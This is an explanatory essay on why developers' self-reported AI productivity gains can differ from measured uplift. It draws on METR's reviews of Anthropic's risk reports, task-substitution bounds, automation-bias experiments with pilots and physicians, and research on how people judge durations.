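# Automation Bias and Self-Reported AI Productivity Gains: When Developers' Estimates and Measurements Disagree

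## What an uplift estimate measures

Uplift is how much more a person or an organisation gets done with AI than without it. The easiest way to estimate it is to ask people. A programmer says that AI makes her twice as productive, and someone takes the median of a few dozen or a few hundred such answers. That figure is hard to check because nobody can observe how much the same programmers would have done in the same month without AI.

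AI companies cite such figures in their safety assessments as evidence of how much their models already speed up the research behind the next ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew on an internal survey of model use for its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in May and held that the survey results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding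 Up the Teams Building AI*, lists employee surveys among the evidence METR examined at Anthropic that autumn, along with model performance data, training compute, staffing figures and roughly 15 interviews.

### Factors, percentages and the perception gap

A speedup factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If AI cuts the time by 50%, the factor is 2; if it cuts the time by 80%, the factor is 5. If the task takes 50% more time with AI, the factor is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and anything below 1 is a slowdown. Because slowdowns all fall between 0 and 1 while speedups have no upper limit, averaging the factors can overstate the time saved. If AI halves the time of one hour-long task and adds half an hour to another, the two factors average 1.33, but the tasks still take two hours in total.

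A productivity gain stated as a percentage can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its employees use Claude in 60% of their work and credit it with a 50% productivity boost. That could mean 50% more output per hour, which is a 1.5x speedup, but some employees may have meant that their work takes half the time, which is a 2x speedup.

Self-reported uplift is the gain a person reports when asked. Measured uplift is calculated from recorded times or outputs, compared with a condition without AI. Some recent measurements use a different baseline. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a gain of one model over another by a factor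 of 1.8. The gain over no AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 helped with the task, but the pilot had no group working without AI.

The perception gap is the difference between self-reported and measured uplift for the same people doing the same work. In METR's trial of early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers by 19%. In the write-up of a later survey, METR (2026) reports that these developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR knows of no other study that has collected both self-reported and measured uplift for the same population using the same metric.

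### Misjudging a quantity, or judging another one

A self-report can go wrong because the respondent misjudges the quantity in the question, or because she accurately judges a different quantity from the one the survey's reader has in mind. Timing the work reveals the first error but does not fix the second, which requires a better question.

METR's early-2025 trial is a fairly clean case of misjudgement. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) describes how the engineers chose their tasks before learning which ones they were allowed to use AI for, so the estimates and the recorded times concerned the same work. Surveys don't fix the tasks in this way. Someone asked how much longer her work would take without AI can think of the tasks she does now or the tasks she would be doing if AI did not exist. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their present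 tasks, and that this inflates their answers.

The difference matters because people change what they work on. When AI makes one kind of work faster, they do more of it, which economists call substitution. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, which Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote for METR in May 2026, therefore separates three measures. "Old tasks" are what fills a typical day before AI is available. "New tasks" are what fills a typical day afterwards, including whatever the person still does by hand.

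- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the worth of a day's work with AI divided by the worth of a day's work without it, once the person has rearranged the day.

Under certain assumptions the measures fall in a fixed order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

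The example in the METR note is a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (packages of code changes that she submits for review). Each takes an hour, and she writes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each activity, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

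Her old day's work, four documents and four pull requests, would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value is between these two figures, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of the product of the two counts, the uplift is 41%.

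Those figures are close enough that a carelessly worded question would cause little error, but the differences between them grow quickly as AI improves. In the note's more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now finishes four of each.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
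|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 hours' work in 6: 33% | 8 hours' work in 4.8: 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 hours' work in 8: 50% | 24 hours' work in 8: 200% |

So an engineer who knows exactly how AI affects her productivity could report a factor of 1.67, 2.24 or 3. If a researcher compared her answer of 3 with the 1.67 from an experiment on old tasks, he would find a large perception gap even though her perception was accurate.

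### Why the order holds, and when it fails

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, treat AI as a fall in prices, with hours as the money. Write t⁰ and t¹ for the hours one unit of a task costs before and after AI, and x⁰ and x¹ for the amounts the person chooses before and after. Adding up over all tasks:

uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

The inequality is about a century old. It comes from the theory of cost-of-living indices, where the same choice arises between pricing last year's shopping basket and this year's.

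If doing more of everything raises value in proportion, AI multiplies the value of an engineer's day by at least the uplift on her old tasks and at most the uplift on her new ones. Suppose the uplift on her old tasks is 1.33. With AI she could do 1.33 times as much of everything she did before in the same eight hours, which would make her day worth 1.33 times as much. If she prefers a different mix of tasks, it must be worth at least that. Now suppose the uplift on her new tasks is 1.5. Before AI, she could have fitted her new mix into her day by scaling it down by a factor of 1.5. She chose another mix, which must have been worth at least as much as the scaled-down one, so the value of her day cannot have risen by more than a factor of 1.5.

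Both halves rest on assumptions. Value has to scale in proportion when every task scales, and the person has to divide her hours to get the most value from them, which requires knowing how much AI speeds up each task. That knowledge is doubtful, since the field's best-known experiment found people wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR's note acknowledges that people divide their time according to perceived uplift and that this can reverse the order. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents and moves two hours a day to them. She then writes six documents and four pull requests, which is ten hours' worth of pre-AI work in eight hours. Her uplift on new tasks is 25%, below the 33% on old ones. The note adds other complications, including that people use AI even when it slows them down because they expect learning it to help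 later, and that there is no standard way to divide a working day into tasks.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bounds can be too wide to be of much use. Cunningham calculates that a fivefold speedup on tasks that took up 10% of the day before AI raises overall output by 8.7% if those tasks cannot substitute for any others, and by 40% if they are fairly good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2). If the 10% is instead the share after AI arrived, the two results are reversed. When a survey records a speedup and a share of time but not the date the share belongs to, an analyst can't tell which case applies. Cunningham notes that time shares from both dates would let an analyst work out the elasticity, and from it the overall gain.

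### Tasks that exist because AI made them cheap

The value and new-task measures differ most for work that nobody would have done by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", by analogy with people who were content with an ordinary car but switch to a Cadillac when it falls to the same price. Cunningham gives an example from his own reading. Suppose he spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT do literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. The speedup is about a hundredfold, and on paper he does about 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. He doesn't believe his productivity has doubled, because without AI he wouldn't have spent his time on most of the work it speeds up.

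Cunningham and Whitfill give a second case. One of them started building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the underlying model could produce a working app in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. They argue that the gain in value was still modest, and cite as evidence that he had built almost no such software before.

That inference is weaker than it looks. If someone passes up a project that would take two months, that shows only that the project was worth less than two months of his time; it may have been worth six weeks. The argument is stronger in his case because earlier tools had already made the apps much faster to build and he still didn't build them, so they must have been worth less than the reduced time too. Few survey respondents provide that kind of history. METR also notes an error in the other direction, since measures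 of speed can miss cases where AI makes more valuable work possible.

Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common and partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times more productive while national output grows only modestly. The same pattern would appear if workers misjudged their own productivity, and aggregate figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

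### Uplift for a whole company

Companies that track AI research care more about the organisation than about any one engineer, and at that level "productivity" has even more possible meanings. Ryan Greenblatt sets out four in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, where he works. He was responding to a fourfold uplift that Anthropic had reported from a staff survey on its Mythos Preview model without making clear what the figure meant.

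Serial labor acceleration is how many times faster all of a company's staff would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to be indifferent between that speedup and keeping its AI. Parallel labor acceleration is how many times larger the staff would have to be, with people of similar skill and knowledge but no AI, for the company to be indifferent between the larger staff and keeping its AI. Current work acceleration is how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI. The share of work done by AI is a fraction, such as the proportion of code lines that a model wrote.

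Two of these correspond to METR's measures. Current work acceleration is uplift on new tasks, measured for the whole company instead of one engineer, and it has the same upward bias. Serial labor acceleration is a form of uplift in value, because it measures how much working time without AI would be worth as much as the present arrangement. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog found even the serial version imperfect, because staff working at several times normal speed would still write less code than staff with AI and would do more of other things. That is true, but the definition only requires the two companies to be equally productive, not to produce the same things.

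Parallel acceleration is worth less than serial acceleration of the same size, because extra people have to coordinate and cannot shorten a chain of experiments in which each step depends on the previous one. *Suppose uplift at the start of 2026 was 1.6x*, a discussion of a forecasting model, estimates that the coding uplift at leading AI companies is equivalent to having 1.6 times as many software engineers, plus the staff to coordinate them. Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess for Anthropic is a serial acceleration of about 1.55. The two figures are close but measure different kinds of acceleration. If output grew only with the 0.4 power of headcount, 1.6 times the engineers would be worth a speedup of 1.2.

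The share of work done by AI is the hardest of the four to convert into anything else. If a model writes 90% of the code, engineers aren't necessarily ten times as productive. Greenblatt guessed that they were less than twice as productive, arguing that AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog replied that this would require a large drop in the quality of committed code, even though developers at good organisations are still responsible for what they submit. The objection has some force, but low-value code is not the only reason the gain would be smaller than tenfold. Engineers also have to specify, read and correct what the model writes, so they don't save 90% of their hours. And if coding took half of an engineer's day and became ten times faster, she would finish her old tasks as a whole only 1.8 times faster.

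Any of these quantities can differ from the pace of AI progress, because research also needs computing power. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that "serial researcher uplift", which Greenblatt calls serial labor acceleration, exceeds 2x at Anthropic. Anthropic has said that AI falls well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa sees no contradiction, since the two statements are probably about different quantities.

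Greenblatt's rough formula shows how much labor acceleration can differ from the speedup in overall AI progress. He assumes that the speed of research is proportional to labor acceleration to the power 0.55, times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a fourfold labor acceleration makes research about 2.15 times faster. He attributes only two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress is about 1.75 times faster. Doubling overall progress would take a labor acceleration of about 5.3, or 3.5 by Kwa's calculation, which uses the same exponents but leaves out training runs. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 both somewhat plausible for labor. With those values, a fourfold labor acceleration would make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times faster, a range that includes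 the doubling Anthropic uses as its threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

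## Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

People can overestimate how much a tool helps them because they don't notice the mistakes it leads them to make. Psychologists have studied such mistakes since the 1990s, first among pilots and later among doctors. They attribute them to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, including its errors, instead of checking for oneself.

Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago developed the idea in experiments for NASA. Skitka's final report to the agency, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. A pilot makes an omission error if she misses an engine fire because no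 alarm sounded. She makes a commission error if she shuts down a healthy engine because its fire alarm sounded, even though its gauges read normal.

Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than it needs, which can lead to omission errors. The broader terms misuse, disuse and abuse come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result. In Parasuraman and Riley's account, how well people monitor a machine depends on their workload, how conspicuous the machine's state is, and how reliable and consistent it is. High reliability can make monitoring worse, because an aid that rarely fails gives its users little reason to check it and little practice at catching failures.

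### Pilots and a fire that wasn't there

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials, on simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials of this kind on a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

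Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots justified the shutdown by recalling several other indicators that confirmed the fire, though the simulator had shown none. Mosier calls this phantom memory. She thinks experience can make it worse, since experienced pilots know what a fire should look like and may see what they expect to see.

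For anyone who relies on self-reports, phantom memory is the most troubling result in this literature. An interviewer who asked these pilots whether they had confirmed the fire would have received a sincere, detailed, and false answer. The interviewer would also have been wrong to treat the pilots' questionnaire answers about proper procedure as a description of what they do.

The experiment has limits as evidence about automation. Shutting down a simulated engine endangers nobody, so a pilot may act faster than he would in the air. Aviation Today also suggests that some pilots may doubt themselves more than they trust the machine, because a pilot who has not followed events closely may assume he has missed something. And a false alarm can't show whether people with an aid are less watchful than people without one, since that comparison requires a group with no aid.

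### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA published that comparison in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator for eight trials of about eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. If a student didn't react to a gauge within ten seconds, the gauge went back to normal and the event counted as missed.

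Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. Over 100 events it was right 88 times, failed to announce an event six times, and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Skitka gives the average results:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
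|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | none given | 3.92 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them, even though the same screen showed an accurate gauge or map.

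Accounts of the experiment often omit that the students with the aid did better overall. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. Each failure therefore reduced correct responses by about four times as much as each success increased them, and the aid helped overall only because it succeeded far more often. An aid that failed on more than about a fifth of the events would have left the students worse off than no aid if they had relied on it just as much. Counting events also treats them as equally important, which they were for students pressing buttons but would not be in an aircraft.

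The students did not rely on the aid because they thought it better than it was. They put its reliability at about 82%, when the true figure was 94%. The ones who made more errors of both kinds tended to be those who believed that the aid made them more accurate, and those who felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. (Skitka's text draws the opposite conclusion from that last correlation, apparently because it treats an estimate of how often the aid failed as a measure of how reliable it seemed.)

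The students who felt most helped by the aid made the most mistakes on the 12 events chosen because the aid failed on them, but this doesn't establish a perception gap. A student who followed the aid closely would also have gained the most on the other 88 events, so she could well have been right that it made her more accurate. Skitka doesn't report how that belief relates to the overall score.

### Failing to look, or looking and not believing

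A person who follows a machine's bad advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and trusted the machine more. The right remedy depends on which happened, since a reminder to check does little for someone who has already checked and drawn the wrong conclusion.

Skitka tried to separate the two with scenarios on paper. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. The students then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they favoured neither source and mostly went with whichever was more reliable. The distance to the nearest airport made no difference. Skitka concluded that the simulator errors came from a failure to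 look.

The scenarios support that conclusion only in part. The students had exact percentages, no other tasks and no time pressure, so the scenarios show that people can weigh a computer's advice sensibly when they are given all the evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to the question in a 2000 simulator experiment. They attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors to both overlooked information and a belief that the automated aid had better judgement.

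Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brings this work together and gives attention the central role. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It is reasonable to give less attention to a machine that seldom fails, but a person who does so may miss a failure. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes and so overlaps with complacency. A person may not look at the gauge, or may look at it without taking in what it shows. The second possibility would help to explain how a pilot can face a panel with no signs of fire and later remember several. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

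The account fits the student experiment, where the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges did not. Two of Skitka's other results complicate it a little. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, so any attention they took away from the gauges did not visibly improve their tracking. They also found the work just as difficult as the unaided students did, and reported just as much effort.

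### What reduces the errors

The obvious remedy for automation bias is to tell people to check the aid's directives. Skitka tested this on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the directives, told another that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

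The on-screen reminder had no effect, and the order to verify had no reliable effect. Students who were taught about the errors followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. That is about a third fewer, but still more than 40% of the bad advice. No form of training reduced omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction gives the user something to verify, whereas nothing prompts her to check when the aid misses an event.

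A second crew member didn't help either. One student in each pair flew while the other monitored the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors as students working alone. Skitka points to social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. In an earlier experiment she cites, people who watched for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who did so alone. She suggests that a computer can have the same effect as a human colleague, because its user treats it as a member of the team.

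The evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some of their pilots accountable for their performance, and it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this was a post hoc finding, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable. In the student experiment of 2000, students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than the rest. Professional pilots are already accountable for their flying, which may be why an experimenter's instruction added so little. None of this work tested accountability for an estimate or a survey answer.

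All of these remedies require more checking, which takes time. In a later experiment that Mosier describes, pilots who saw conflicting information took longer to make a diagnosis, looked at more indicators and double-checked more often. When the experimenters hurried them, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

### Wrong advice in the clinic

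For decades, doctors have used software that suggests diagnoses or warns about prescriptions, and some of its advice is wrong. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias in 2012 and found the effect fairly robust across healthcare, aviation and other fields. Where they could pool results, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. They listed measures that might reduce the bias, including training users, emphasizing their accountability, making advice less prominent on the screen, and displaying information without a recommendation.

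Some later experiments report much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

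Unlike these older aids, language models give explanations in fluent, confident prose. This plausibly makes automation bias worse, according to the review, but it found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers have found, however, that doctors follow bad advice from a language model.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized controlled trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to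 scored the reasoning at 84.9% on average with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. Bad advice still misled physicians who had taken the course, though without an untrained group nobody can tell whether the course helped. A larger problem is that both groups had AI advice, so the difference between them can overstate the harm compared with having no AI. For example, a physician who would have missed a diagnosis on her own, but got it right with good advice and missed it with bad advice, adds to the difference even though the bad advice left her no worse off than no advice. The 26% in the 2012 review comes from comparisons with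 no advice, so it is a better measure of harm. The larger numbers from experiments like this one therefore do not show that language models are worse than older software.

The same reservation applies to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment in breast imaging. Radiology residents judged cases with a language model's estimate of cancer risk, which the researchers had falsified in one version. The residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of readings with a correct estimate and 67.3% with a false one. Early-stage residents accounted for most of the drop, while advanced residents did about as well with either estimate. The performance of Dratsch's experienced radiologists did drop, so experience seems to offer partial protection at best.

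Noticing that advice is poor doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians answered once alone and again after seeing a model's response. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, even though they tended to rate those responses as neutral or poor. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The statistical uncertainty is very large, and an unchanged answer may only mean that the physician rightly ignored the model. Still, the ratings suggest that users sometimes notice poor advice.

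One trial in ordinary practice found no sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The evidence is weaker than that, because if the chatbot and the physician usually agreed, the notes would look alike whether or not the physician had reasoned independently. Only cases in which the chatbot was wrong could show whether physicians were deferring to it, and the comparison did not single those out.

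### Giving up on a good aid

People also make the opposite error of relying on automation too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) contrasts two cases. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

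In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied how people come to reject an automated aid. Students judged whether photographs of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated detector. At first they considered the detector trustworthy, but after they saw it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. An explanation of why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when the detector did not deserve it.

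Disuse may also partly explain why good models don't always make doctors better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own. Physicians would get that result if they overrode good advice, but also if they asked the model the wrong questions.

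*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces misuse and disuse partly to wrong estimates of how useful the automated and manual options are. People answering a survey on AI uplift make a similar estimate. A programmer who gave up on a coding tool after one bad week may correctly report that it does nothing for her, but her answer will still be a poor guide to what the tool could do.

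### From missed errors to overestimated gains

In these experiments, researchers measured missed events, wrong decisions and sometimes which information people looked at. They rarely asked participants how much faster the aid had made them, or how well they thought they had done compared with working alone, so the measurements can seldom be compared with self-reports. The literature establishes that people check automated work too little and can be unaware of it, but not that they overestimate their productivity.

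Automation bias suggests how developers' estimates and measurements could disagree. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a piece of code by hand. With AI, she produces it in 20 minutes, including a quick skim, and reports a speedup factor of 3. She misses an error in the code, and a month later a colleague spends 50 minutes finding and repairing it. The job has now taken 70 minutes instead of 60, a speedup factor of 0.86. Her estimate was accurate for the part of the work she saw, and checking the code even less would have made her seem faster.

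Timing her work would not necessarily expose this. If the researchers stop timing when she submits the code, their measured uplift is also 3 and the perception gap is zero, even though both figures are wrong. They would find a gap only if they included the repair time or graded the quality of her code.

A perception gap can also arise without automation bias. A programmer who reads every generated line, catches every error and rewrites half the code has not over-relied on the model. She may still believe the job took 40 minutes when it took 70, because people can misjudge their own speed even when they make no mistakes.

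## How people judge their own speed and performance when a tool helps

Few people time their own work, so when asked in a survey how much faster a tool makes them, most have to rely on impressions such as how much they like the tool, how hard the work felt, or how long they remember it taking. Psychologists compared all three with measurements long before chatbots existed. In newer experiments, people work with a chatbot and estimate their times or scores, and researchers compare the estimates with the actual results.

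### Preference, effort and performance

People usually prefer the tool they do better with. In 1994, Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy compared users' preferences with their performance across 57 studies of computer interfaces and found that the two agreed in about three quarters of cases. Choosing at random between two interfaces would produce agreement in half. A preference also shows only which tool someone thinks is better, while people answering a survey on uplift have to estimate how much better it is.

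Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, obtained the raw data from 73 later studies. Users who worked faster tended to be more satisfied, but the correlation was only 0.196 (1 is a perfect relationship), so differences in speed accounted for about 4% of the variation in satisfaction. The interface that users preferred or rated as more satisfying was about 20% faster than the other.

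Five of the studies came closer to asking about uplift, because they asked users about their speed, for instance how quickly the system had let them finish. The answers had an average correlation of 0.30 with the recorded times, and the correlation was negative in two of the five studies. Six studies asked users to judge their own accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.22. Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish either average from zero, and they call both correlations negligible. With so few studies, it would be safer to call them unknown, since 0.30 is larger than the 0.196 that they accept as real based on 45 studies. A correlation also can't reveal a bias that all users share. It would be perfect even if every user believed she had worked exactly twice as fast as she really had.

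The timing of the question may also matter. In an experiment described in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, the confidence users reported in their accuracy during the work predicted their performance better than the ratings they gave the system afterwards.

In 1995, Andre and Wickens used the term "preference-performance dissociation" for cases where people prefer one tool but perform better with another. Yeh and Wickens had already found a similar mismatch between perceived effort and performance in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (1984). They gave people a tracking task, which involved controlling a moving cursor, and a memory task, which involved deciding whether an item belonged to a memorised set. Relative to how well people performed, doing easy versions of both tasks at once felt harder than doing a difficult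 version of one. This mismatch was statistically significant in eight or nine of ten comparisons, depending on how Yeh and Wickens scaled the scores.

In one of their experiments, a second symbol on the screen predicted where the cursor was heading. This aid greatly improved tracking, but people's workload ratings understated the benefit, apparently because they now had two things to watch. Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, explain such results by noting that work feels harder the more effort people invest and the more they have to hold in mind. Performance also depends on how efficiently they use that effort and whether simultaneous tasks compete for the same mental resources. So people can sense how hard they are trying more easily than how much their effort achieves.

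A programmer who lets a model write her code may therefore find the work easier and conclude that it is also faster. Another who supervises four AI agents at once may feel overloaded and underestimate how much she gets done. Both examples are extrapolations, since Yeh and Wickens asked participants about workload and did not have them estimate time saved.

### How long did it take?

In a prospective time judgement, people know beforehand that they will have to estimate a duration. In a retrospective judgement, they are asked unexpectedly afterwards and have to estimate from memory. Block, Hancock and Zakay concluded from a 2010 meta-analysis that mental load has opposite effects on the two kinds of judgement. A demanding task seems shorter to people who know they will be asked, because it draws their attention away from the passing of time. It seems longer to people who don't know, perhaps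 because they remember more of what happened.

*The effect of attention and working memory* provides evidence for the effect on prospective judgements. People estimated periods of 30 to 90 seconds while doing a memory task, and the harder the task, the more they underestimated the time. The evidence for the opposite effect on retrospective judgements is weaker. In *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time*, the same people made both kinds of judgement, and mental load did not affect the two differently. The length of the period did, with retrospective estimates lower than prospective ones at 45 seconds and higher at 90.

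How fast time seems to pass is different from how long people think a period lasted. According to *Physical Time Within Human Time*, time in a waiting room can feel slow and still, in retrospect, seem shorter than it was. A survey respondent who says that work with AI "flies by" has therefore not estimated how long it took.

All these experiments concern seconds or minutes, whereas surveys usually ask about work that ended days or weeks ago. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people underestimate how long future tasks will take because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. Roy and Christenfeld tested this idea with two experiments in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (2007). Memories and predictions were biased in similar ways, and experience with the task and a delay before the estimate affected both alike. People did not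 underestimate how long a task took when it was new to them, as expected if the error comes from memory.

The bias also depends on the length of the task. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) used tasks lasting between one and 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate those shorter than two minutes and underestimate the longer ones. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) found in three experiments, reported in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, that people predicted durations more accurately once they knew how long a task had taken them or others.

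### Prompting, waiting and reviewing

A speedup factor is the ratio of two durations, so a bias distorts it only if it changes them by different proportions. Suppose a job took 60 minutes by hand and would take 40 with AI. Someone who underestimates every duration by 20% would put these at 48 and 32 minutes, and the factor would still be 1.5. If she underestimates long tasks by a larger percentage than short ones, she will understate a large speedup, but she won't mistake a slowdown for a speedup as long as the longer job still seems longer to her.

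She would make that mistake only if she underestimated her time with AI in particular, and idle waiting might cause her to do so. Suppose the job takes 70 minutes with AI, of which she spends 15 writing prompts, 25 waiting and 30 reviewing the output. If little happens while she waits and she later remembers only half of that time, she would estimate 57.5 minutes in total, slightly less than the 60 the job takes by hand. If she watches the clock instead, the wait may feel like 35 minutes, and she would estimate 80 minutes in total and report a larger slowdown than the real one.

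On Block, Hancock and Zakay's account, work that needs more attention should seem shorter to someone keeping track of time and longer to someone looking back. Prompting and reviewing need attention, but so does writing code by hand, perhaps more. If AI lowers the overall load, people looking back should remember the AI-assisted hours as shorter and overestimate their uplift, while people keeping track of time should underestimate it. If reviewing unfamiliar code is harder than writing one's own, both predictions reverse. The failed replication makes these predictions uncertain for retrospective judgements, which are the kind most surveys collect.

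Respondents also have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. If people underestimate how long familiar tasks take, they will guess too low and understate their uplift. This bias would not explain why the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did the opposite and overestimated theirs. It might fade in people who have used AI for so long that working by hand has become unfamiliar.

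### Forecasts of time saved with a chatbot

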